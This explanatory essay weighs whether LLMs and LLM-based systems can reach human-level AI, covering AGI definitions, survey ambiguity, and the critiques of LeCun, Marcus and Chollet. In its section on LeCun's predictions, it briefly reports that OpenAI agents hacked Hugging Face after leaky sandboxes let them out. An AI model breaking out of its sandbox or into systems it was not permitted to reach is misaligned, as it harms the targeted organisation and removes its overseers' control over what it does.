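# Can Large Language Models Reach Human-Level AI? Disagreement Among Experts, Non-Experts and Generations of Researchers

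## What it means to say that language models can reach human-level AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Researchers disagree about whether larger or extended LLMs can reach human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Some expect a few more years of the present methods to be enough. Others think the field still lacks one or more basic ideas, and a few regard language models as a detour. The disagreement is partly about how the technology will develop, but it also arises because people use "language model", "current approaches" and "human-level" in different senses, and it is often unclear which sense a quoted speaker meant.

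### How the systems work

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. Most leading models use the same design, the transformer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence.

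In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Suppose that a training text contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". The model receives "17 × 24 =" and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word, a fragment of a word, a number or a symbol). If it gives 408 a probability of 5%, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly. Once repeated adjustments have raised the probability to 60%, the penalty is about 0.5. These percentages are invented, but developers repeat this procedure over trillions of tokens. The model tends to pick up whatever regularities lower the penalty, such as spelling, facts, style, and some arithmetic that carries over to problems that were not in the training text.

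The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it produces whole attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Given 17 × 24, it might produce a hundred attempts, some giving only a wrong number and others working through 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. A checking program rewards the attempts that end in 408, and training makes the steps that led there more probable. No human needs to have written those steps, so the model is no longer only imitating existing text.

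Developers can also give the model tools. When the model outputs a request for a calculator, a surrounding program does the calculation and inserts the answer, 408, into the text that the model continues. Web search, a file of notes and the ability to run code work in much the same way. An LLM-based system is the model together with such additions, including any reinforcement learning. People call the system an agent when it pursues a goal through many steps with little human supervision.

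Scaling, by contrast, means increasing a model's size, training data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. A bigger model trained on more text would get more products like 17 × 24 right at the first attempt, even though it learns in the same way. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that describe how prediction errors shrink as these inputs grow. Scaling is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

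### Four claims that people run together

The dispute contains at least four claims about the role of language models, and they need names.

1. The scaling-alone claim: existing methods, given more resources and no new basic idea, will reach human-level AI.
2. The extended-system claim: LLM-based systems will reach it with further training, tools and memory, and still without a new basic idea.
3. The component claim: language models will be one part of human-level AI, beside something that nobody has invented yet.
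4. The marginal-role claim: language models will contribute little to it.

Short accounts of the debate tend to omit the middle of this list. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that tests AI systems, distinguishes people who believe that a few more years of scaling will be enough from people who believe that fundamentally new approaches are necessary. The extended-system claim has no clear place in that division, even though the briefing attributes recent progress to better algorithms as well as to scaling.

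The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI (2025), a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives one reason for the component claim. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that an agent that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act in the world. But it mentions good work on adapting language models to write plans for robots, and it leaves open whether existing models could improve a robot's understanding. The chapter therefore still treats language models as a possible component. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, goes much further and calls deep neural networks in general poor candidates for human-level AI. This is stronger than the marginal-role claim because it also rules out most of the systems that a language model might plausibly be combined with.

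The same researcher can give these claims very different odds. Marta, a hypothetical machine translation researcher, thinks that if human-level AI arrives at all, there is a 10% chance that scaling alone will be enough, a 40% chance that it will be enough only once developers add known kinds of training and tools (the extended-system claim), a 40% chance that language models will need a partner that has not yet been invented (the component claim), and a 10% chance that they will play hardly any role. She therefore doubts that scaling alone will be enough, thinks there is a 50% chance that no new basic idea is needed, and is 90% confident that language models will be a substantial part of the result. Three journalists who each asked her about one of these could accurately report a sceptic, an undecided scientist and a believer. If she later concludes that a file of notes can never replace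 real learning, she will move probability from the extended-system claim to the component claim, but her estimate for scaling alone need not change.

Something like this happened in the reporting of an AAAI survey. The survey asked researchers about scaling up current AI approaches in general, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the answers as a judgement on scaling up large language models. The headline's "dead end" is even further from the survey question, because it suggests the marginal-role claim. Marta would have answered the survey with "unlikely" and disagreed with the headline.

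### What counts as human level

Each of the four claims also needs a definition of human-level AI. Most companies and surveys call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their definitions differ enough to change whether a claim is true.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The definition does not exempt physical work. The survey also included separate questions about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better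 and more cheaply. Respondents put a 50% chance of automating all occupations about seventy years later than a 50% chance of HLMI, although tasks and occupations sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why.

The abbreviation HLMI has had two meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers, defines it in one chapter as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This wording comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a far lower bar than the definition Grace and colleagues gave their respondents. The RAND report repeats it when discussing the figures from Grace and colleagues.

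A second family of definitions compares AI with human minds instead of human workers. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They test ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and AGI requires 100%. The score excludes motor skills, touch and specialised professional know-how.

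The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts and forecasters, returns to a definition based on work but excludes physical work. The main text of its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page describes the target differently, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

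Whether a system counts as human-level AI can depend on these choices. For example, a hypothetical system might prove theorems at research level and answer questions well in every field, but be unable to retain what it learns from one week to the next. It could never learn a new job over several months as a new employee does.

A system that can prove theorems but cannot store new memories fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Proving theorems adds nothing to its score, because the mathematics test only covers arithmetic through calculus. It loses 10% for the missing memory storage, so it could score at most 90% even if it were perfect at everything else. GPT-5, the OpenAI model of 2025, had a somewhat similar profile, with full marks in mathematics, zero in long-term memory storage and 57% overall, against 27% for GPT-4. These scores are little evidence of how later models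 would perform. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, agrees that such a "jagged" profile does not pass, and adds that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

HLMI is harder to apply. The imaginary system fails if learning a job over months counts as a task. If a task is something one can specify and finish in an afternoon, the gap in its memory might never show, although it would still have to master physical work. A respondent who read "task" in that narrow way and "occupation" more broadly would have a reason to give the two very different dates, but this is only a guess about the seventy-year gap.

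It is also unclear whether a language model could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The system may fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and because the standard is performance in 2025, it does not have to learn any occupation that appears later. It would meet the definition if its training covered all existing office work and nine-tenths of that work needed no knowledge built up on the job. I suspect few managers would agree that so much of the work can be done without such knowledge.

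A system with no lasting memory might still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because the definition requires only "most" such work. The same system would clearly fail METR's own definition, which includes complex projects that last months. It would do worst under the proposal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which argues that human cognition is not very general and proposes measuring intelligence by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

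None of these definitions mentions language models. The only condition in the HLMI question is that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and that activity may well produce new basic ideas. Someone who expects HLMI within ten years may hold any of the four claims, so forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are at best indirect evidence of what people think about LLMs. A single agreed definition would not end the dispute either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

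### Why "current approaches" is a moving label

Many survey questions ask about current methods without naming a technology, so their meaning depends on when they were asked. In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, a survey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language, about scaling up "current systems and methods". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that a large majority rejected the idea that this could solve practically every important problem in NLP. That goal is narrower than human-level AI, and the methods in use at the time were different from later ones.

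At that time progress came largely from bigger models and more data and computing power in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while the system is in use. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, have improved most in mathematics, coding and science. Agents have become more capable and reliable, though they still make basic errors. A researcher who reads "current approaches" in 2026 will probably think of a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning that writes out long chains of reasoning, runs code and searches the web.

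So the same person can answer "no" in 2022 and "yes" in 2026 without changing their mind. Even if today's systems solved everything on the 2022 list, it would be unclear which side had been right. An optimist could point out that the core is still a transformer that predicts tokens. A sceptic could reply that scaling alone had not been enough, and that developers had to add a different kind of training. Both arguments would be reasonable, because nobody has settled what counts as a new and basic idea. Reinforcement learning, for example, is decades older than LLMs, but its large-scale use to train them to reason is recent.

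Memory may raise the same problem next. If a plain file of notes were all the memory an agent needed to learn a job, that would support the extended-system claim. If someone had to invent a way to keep updating a model's weights on the job without damaging its existing knowledge, most people would call that a new idea and count it as support for the component claim. A mixture of the two seems at least as likely, and people would still disagree about which claim it supported.

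Some surveys reduce the ambiguity. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) asked one question about whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent and another about "future systems based on a similar technology", and found less scepticism about the future systems. "Similar" is also vague, but readers can tell that the two answers concern different things. Ambiguity can also arise within one project because the models change while it is under way. The AAAI panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025), and OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024.

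### Who is an expert, and in what

An expert is someone whose training or work gives them specialised knowledge relevant to the question. A non-expert lacks that knowledge and, in surveys, is usually a member of the general public. Surveys differ in whom they recruit as experts. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 303 people who completed the survey by Højer and colleagues came from NLP, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute reports separately on the public and on superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts but may not know much about AI.

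These people know different things. A linguist can judge whether a model's command of grammar resembles a speaker's but may have no idea what the next large training run will look like. An engineer at an AI laboratory may have seen unreleased results but know little about how children learn. A superforecaster is practiced at turning scattered evidence into probabilities but has to take most of the technical premises from other people. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The Forecasting Research Institute counts economists on its panel as experts, which makes sense for questions about wages. But on whether a transformer can learn a job from experience, an economist's knowledge may be closer to the public's than to the engineer's.

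## Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher who denies that language models can reach human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that in the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He also led AI research at Meta for about twelve years. He objects to what language models learn to predict, not to neural networks or to training them on enormous amounts of data.

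### From the 2022 paper to AMI Labs

LeCun set out his own plan in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a position paper of June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. He asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. He proposes a machine with several trainable parts. One perceives the current situation. A world model predicts how the situation would change under each action the machine might take, a cost module scores those predictions, and an actor searches for the actions that lead to the best score. The machine would learn most of what it knows by watching, and language plays no essential role in the design.

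His statements about LLMs have become broader since then. In February 2025, while still at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. Taken literally, this rejects only the claim that scaling alone is enough. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), which reported the remark, added that most academics in the field seem to agree. At Davos in January 2026, he went further and said that LLMs will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). The same month, he told MIT Technology Review that the idea of scaling LLMs up to human level is "simply false", as quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

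In a Wired interview quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun agreed that LLMs were becoming really good at generating code, but he thought this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. One of his reasons was Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs, and he says his opinion of them had made him unpopular there. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and develops world models. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. AMI announced its first funding round, of $1.03 billion, on 10 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new investment, and the backers include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm (Oreskovic, 2026). In early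 June, according to Tech Times, AMI had about a dozen staff and no product. Like the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, LeCun now has a financial interest in whether LLMs succeed, but he stands to gain if they fall short.

### Compounding error

LeCun has used this argument in talks since 2023. Newspapers summarize it in a single sentence. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, for example, says that LLMs predict text one token at a time, so their errors "accumulate exponentially". The full argument has three premises.

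1. At every step the model has some probability e of making an error that takes it outside the set of good answers.
2. That probability is the same at each step, whatever happened before.
3. Once the answer has gone wrong, it stays wrong.

The probability of getting through n steps without error is then (1−e)^n. If e, the error rate per step, is 1%, a model completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. So a model that looks reliable on short answers would almost always fail on a long project.

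The algebra is right, but it does not set a fixed limit on how long a task LLMs can complete. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula rules out long tasks for LLMs only if e stops falling, and METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete (covered later) give little sign that this kind of progress has stopped.

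The premise that a wrong answer stays wrong is the weakest of the three. A model working out 17 × 24 might mistakenly write 17 × 4 = 58 and arrive at 398. If it then checks the result by dividing 398 by 24, it will not get 17 and can redo the multiplication.

Suppose a system that has gone off track gets back on with probability r at each step. Let p be the long-run share of time it spends off track. In the long run it must leave the track as often as it returns, so (1−p)e = pr, which gives p = e/(e+r). For e = 1% and r = 20%, p is about 5%. The system settles near this value within about twenty steps, so it has about a 95% chance of being on track at step 1,000, compared with 0.004% without recovery.

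Checking its own work helps a model only to the extent that the check catches the errors the model makes. If r is 1% instead of 20%, the system spends half its time off track. A careless check can also "correct" steps that were right, which raises e. An average recovery rate can hide errors that are never corrected. Suppose the model quickly spots nine errors in ten, but the tenth comes from a false assumption, such as that a command moves files when it deletes them. The model will make that mistake and then fail to catch it on rereading. If such errors occur in 0.1% of steps, the old formula applies to them, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is only 37%. The same holds for errors that the model notices at once but cannot undo, such as a payment to the wrong account. The argument from compounding error is therefore serious for errors that the model cannot detect or undo,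 but much less informative about long answers in general.

Outside checks raise r where self-checking fails. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The original proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could repair, the proof would succeed about three times in a hundred million. This is a commentator's account, a human took part, and few areas outside mathematics have such a strict checker. But if the account is right, whatever produced the proof repaired a very large number of errors.

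LeCun could answer that a system which drafts, checks and revises is no longer just predicting tokens. That would defend the formula for a bare LLM, but it would not affect the claim about extended systems, because that claim is about LLMs with exactly these additions.

Errors also accumulate in LeCun's own preferred architecture. The robot models in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) use each prediction as input for the next. When the researchers trained the models on only two steps of their own output, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. With ten steps, performance rose predictably with computing power. In these simulated tests, the robot also used a camera to look at the scene again after each action and then made a new plan. This let it recover from errors, as a coding agent can by running its program.

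### What a child sees and what a model reads

According to Dina, LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that young children get more knowledge of the world by looking around than the largest chatbot gets from everything written on the internet. He has supported this comparison for years with an estimate in bytes. In the version he posted on X in March 2024, the child received about fifty times as much data as the model. In later talks he assumed more training text and a much lower data rate for the optic nerve, which made the two amounts nearly equal. The totals below are calculated from his inputs.

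| | March 2024 post | Later talks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a model reads | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, in bytes** | **2 × 10^13** | **9 × 10^13** |
| Hours a four-year-old has been awake | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Vision, in bytes** | **1.2 × 10^15** | **1.2 × 10^14** |
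| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

LeCun's lower estimate of the optic nerve's data rate cuts the child's data advantage by a factor of ten, and his higher estimate of the amount of text cuts it by another factor of 4.5. We cannot conclude much from an estimate that changes this much when he revises a few uncertain inputs. Even parity would be striking, though, because the child has had only four years to take in data.

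The larger difficulty is that bytes may not measure anything useful. On the lower estimate, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes, about as many as a hundred long novels contain. LeCun answers that redundancy helps learning, because a system can only learn to predict a hidden part of a scene if the rest of the scene contains information about it. He is right, but if most of the bytes repeat each other, their total does not measure how much there was to learn. Children born blind are a harder case for him. They receive almost none of the visual bytes in the table, yet they still acquire language, common sense and the ability to plan. Their example shows that the number of visual bytes is not the quantity that matters, though it does not show that text is enough, because they still have touch, hearing and a body.

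*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which LeCun co-authored, provides a more direct test. The paper describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model's understanding is far below a four-year-old's. The comparison is rough, because the model is small, processes short clips at low resolution and cannot touch anything. Still, if a child's advantage came mainly from the amount of visual data, one would expect this much video to have brought the model closer.

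LeCun's latest paper on the subject, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), compared text models with an image model that had never seen text. Each model turns its inputs into lists of numbers, called representations, and places similar inputs close together. For each picture and its matching text, the researchers measured what share of the ten nearest other items were the same in a text model and the image model. A perfect match would score 1.

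They trained one kind of text model to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene, and another to predict the next token, as LLMs do. On the same collection of texts, training on paired descriptions took 21.6 million samples to reach the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, 42 times as many. Their best text model, with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights), scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

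This supports LeCun's view that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn about the world. It does not support the argument from bytes, because the winning model was also trained only on text, and on far less of it than the LLM. The study is also limited as evidence against LLMs, because the training texts came from web images, which suits a test about images, and a model that arranges captions well cannot write a program or hold a conversation. Balestriero and LeCun also accept that LLMs align more closely with vision models as they get larger.

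### World models and JEPA

LeCun's third argument, which he now puts first, is that a system must predict what its actions will lead to in order to act sensibly. Tech Times quotes him as saying that LLMs "can't predict the consequences of their actions", and he argues that more text will not teach them to. He concludes that something else has to supply a world model, and his candidate is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in the 2022 paper.

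A video might show a ball rolling behind a tree on a windy day. A model that generates the next frames pixel by pixel has to give every leaf a position, which nobody could predict, and it uses much of its capacity on that. A JEPA only has to predict a representation of the scene, which can include the ball coming out on the other side and omit the leaves.

In the version of Assran and colleagues, training hides patches of a video. An encoder E turns the visible part x into representations, and a predictor P uses them to guess the representations of the hidden patches. A second encoder, Ē, computes the correct answers from the full video y. Slightly simplified, training makes this difference as small as possible:

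‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If both encoders gave every video the same representation, the prediction would always be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the researchers set the weights of Ē to a slowly changing running average of the weights of E, instead of training Ē directly.

To control a robot, the researchers add a predictor that also takes an action as input. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate. The system tries many sequences of actions in its predictor, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to its representation of the goal, and varies them to find better ones. The robot then begins to carry out the best sequence. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates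 pixels took about 4 minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models.

V-JEPA 2 did well at recognising motion, with 77.3% accuracy on a standard test. It beat the previous best model by 44% in relative terms at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could pick up and place objects in two laboratories from which it had no data.

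Zholus and colleagues, a group centred at Meta that does not include LeCun, have since built the largest predictor of this type, with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot and gave it the goal as a single picture. For context, they also tested two robot models, π0-FAST and π0.5, that take written instructions.

| Success on a real robot arm | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
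|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is loose, as the researchers warn, because the systems differ in their training as well as in how they receive the goal. The text-driven models may have failed at lifting only because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data. They were still better at pick and place, the hardest of the three tasks. JEPA works on real robots, but it has not yet clearly outperformed systems that use language. A robot that moves an object to the right place 27% of the time is also far from the household robots whose absence LeCun cites against LLMs.

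Scale matters for RoboJEPA too. Its prediction errors fell smoothly as computing power grew, and no model with less than a certain amount of training succeeded at a simulated pushing task. So the dispute between LeCun and the LLM companies is largely about what to scale.

None of this shows that LLMs lack a world model. An LLM has to continue stories in which people drop glasses and programs in which variables change value, and it does better if it tracks what would happen next. Balestriero and LeCun found partial agreement between LLMs and vision models, which suggests that LLMs learn some of the structure of the world this way. But a model that arranges captions as a vision model arranges pictures may still not know what an action will do, and their theory does not cover world models that predict the effects of actions. LeCun's claim that planning requires such predictions is very plausible,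 but his claim that LLMs cannot make them needs evidence about what LLMs do, and his record on that subject is mixed.

### How his predictions turned out

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun described an object lying on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. He thought that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that a model trained on text would therefore never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". By 2023, ChatGPT was answering the question correctly, even when running GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text. His example soon became famous, so later models' training data may have included it, but they also answer variations correctly, such as one with a cup on a tray. His premise seems to have been wrong, because text can convey the fact without explaining it, as when a writer describes someone bumping into a table and spilling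 the coffee.

In January 2026 LeCun said he could not imagine building agentic systems that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Since he also holds that LLMs cannot do this, it seems to follow that LLMs cannot power real agents. In October, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he replied, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. These positions are hard to reconcile, because breaking into a company's systems takes many steps, and an agent that could not predict what its next command would do could hardly complete them. LeCun may mean something more demanding by "agentic", such as a system that foresees harm and avoids it. On that reading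 the incident rather supports him, but his claim would rule out much less of what LLMs might accomplish.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the current LLM paradigm would last three to five more years, and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. A year later, Kahn wrote that LLMs underpin all the leading AI models, and LeCun himself complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled". He could still be proved right by January 2030, but so far the field has not moved toward his view.

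LeCun's forecasts about what text can teach and what a text-trained system can do on a computer have fared badly, but his claims about the physical world have held up better. In January 2026 he pointed out that systems that pass the bar exam had not led to domestic robots or cars that drive themselves under all conditions, and the robot results above are consistent with that.

### Which of the four claims he rejects

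LeCun rejects both the scaling-alone claim and the extended-system claim. Adding images and video to an LLM would not satisfy him if the system still worked by generating the next element, an approach that Tech Times reports he considers a dead end for video and robotics. The component claim fits him best, though what he accepts is less clear than what he rejects. When he calls LLMs a dead end, he sounds like a supporter of the marginal-role claim. But his 2025 forecast said only that they would lose their central place, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* reported in March 2026 that the case for AMI had shifted slightly, towards presenting world models as a complementary route.

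LeCun therefore disagrees less with some of his opponents than headlines suggest. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the developer of the Gemini models, said at the same Davos meeting that AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", including continual learning and better memory. He also gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

Assran and colleagues have already built such a combination by connecting V-JEPA 2, a JEPA video model, to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. The combined system achieved the best results among systems of its size on several tests. The video model supplied information about what was happening in the scene, and the language model processed the question and generated the answer.

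## Other reasons experts doubt that language models are enough

Other well-known critics doubt LLMs for reasons that do not depend on LeCun's arguments about compounding errors and world models, and they disagree with each other about what to do instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants people to program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field keeps making the mistake of building in human knowledge.

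### Gary Marcus on reliability

Marcus's basic argument is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. If it receives 1010, for example, it should output 1010. All its training examples are even numbers, so they all end in 0. People who see a few of these examples guess that the rule is "repeat the number" and answer 1111 with 1111, but the network outputs 1110. Because the correct last digit was 0 in every example, training only pushed the last output unit towards 0.

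A rule with a variable ("whatever x is, output x") handles odd numbers at once. Marcus calls such rules symbolic. He holds that a network without them will be unreliable wherever a problem differs enough from its training data, and that more data only changes where this happens. At the World Science Festival, he said that LLMs approximate how people use words, and that it was always obvious this would not be enough for AGI. In December 2025 he complained that models hallucinate (state invented facts) even when users tell them not to, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He does think LLMs are useful for coding, writing and brainstorming, where people stay directly involved. But in a New York Times essay quoted in Simanaitis' *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (2025), he wrote that LLMs, however large, "have never been worthy of our trust".

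His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call it the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, though they admit the label covers a "broad church" of designs. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, proposes a similar approach that combines language with Bayesian models of thought and probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge as code. Symbolic methods also have wide support among the researchers AAAI surveyed.

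The argument assumes that networks cannot learn to use variables from data alone. Marcus's small network could not, but transformers can, at least for copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes circuits inside transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If a text contains the same random string twice, these circuits let the model predict the second copy, even though the string never appeared in training. This is very close to following the rule "whatever x is, output x". Transformers are less reliable at longer procedures. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 correctly without help may still fail to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, although the school method is the same for both.

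In practice, LLMs do long multiplication by writing a short program and running it. Marcus sees this as support for his view. In a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argues that the big companies have adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, while maintaining in public that scaling alone will work. He has a point, because the interpreter that runs the program follows rules exactly, which the model alone does not do. But Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) reports that he also demands something stronger, that humans program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms. Coding agents do not meet that demand, because the model writes the rules for each new problem, using a programming language that people built.

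Marcus therefore rejects the scaling-alone claim, but it is unclear whether he rejects the extended-system claim, because that depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. If running code is enough, he nearly agrees with the people who expect LLMs with tools to be enough. If people have to supply the rules, he holds the component claim. In his New York Times essay, he forecast that neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling" by the end of the decade. This has arguably happened already under the first definition, but there is little sign of it under the second.

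A fairly inexpensive experiment could test the underlying claim about networks. If a model on its own learned multiplication from short examples and then multiplied hundred-digit numbers without error, pattern learning would have produced the symbolic rule. The narrow version of his remedy would fail if an agent could run a company's accounts unsupervised for a year without being programmed with accounting rules.

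Marcus also told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". He may be right about LLMs that developers only make larger, but his judgement looks poor for LLM-based systems. The clearest evidence against it comes from a test that another sceptic designed.

### François Chollet on novelty

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that most tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is roughly this:

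intelligence ≈ difficulty of the generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two players reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. An LLM that passes a law exam after reading most of the internet may be closer to the second player.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair, the input, into the second, the output. In an invented example, the input contains several grey shapes with holes in them, and a small key in the corner pairs one hole with red and two holes with blue. In the output, each shape is coloured according to its number of holes, as the key specifies. The test-taker receives a new grid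 with a different key, in which one hole means green, and has to produce the whole output correctly. The test-taker has to count and know what a shape is, but needs no facts about the world, so memorised knowledge should be of little use.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, has tested each version on people. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version, and at least two of them solved it, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This shows that people can solve the tasks without training, but not that a typical person would score 100%, because a task could qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

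LLMs did very badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In 2025, The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 0% and that o3, a reasoning model, scored 1–2%. Leading models' scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

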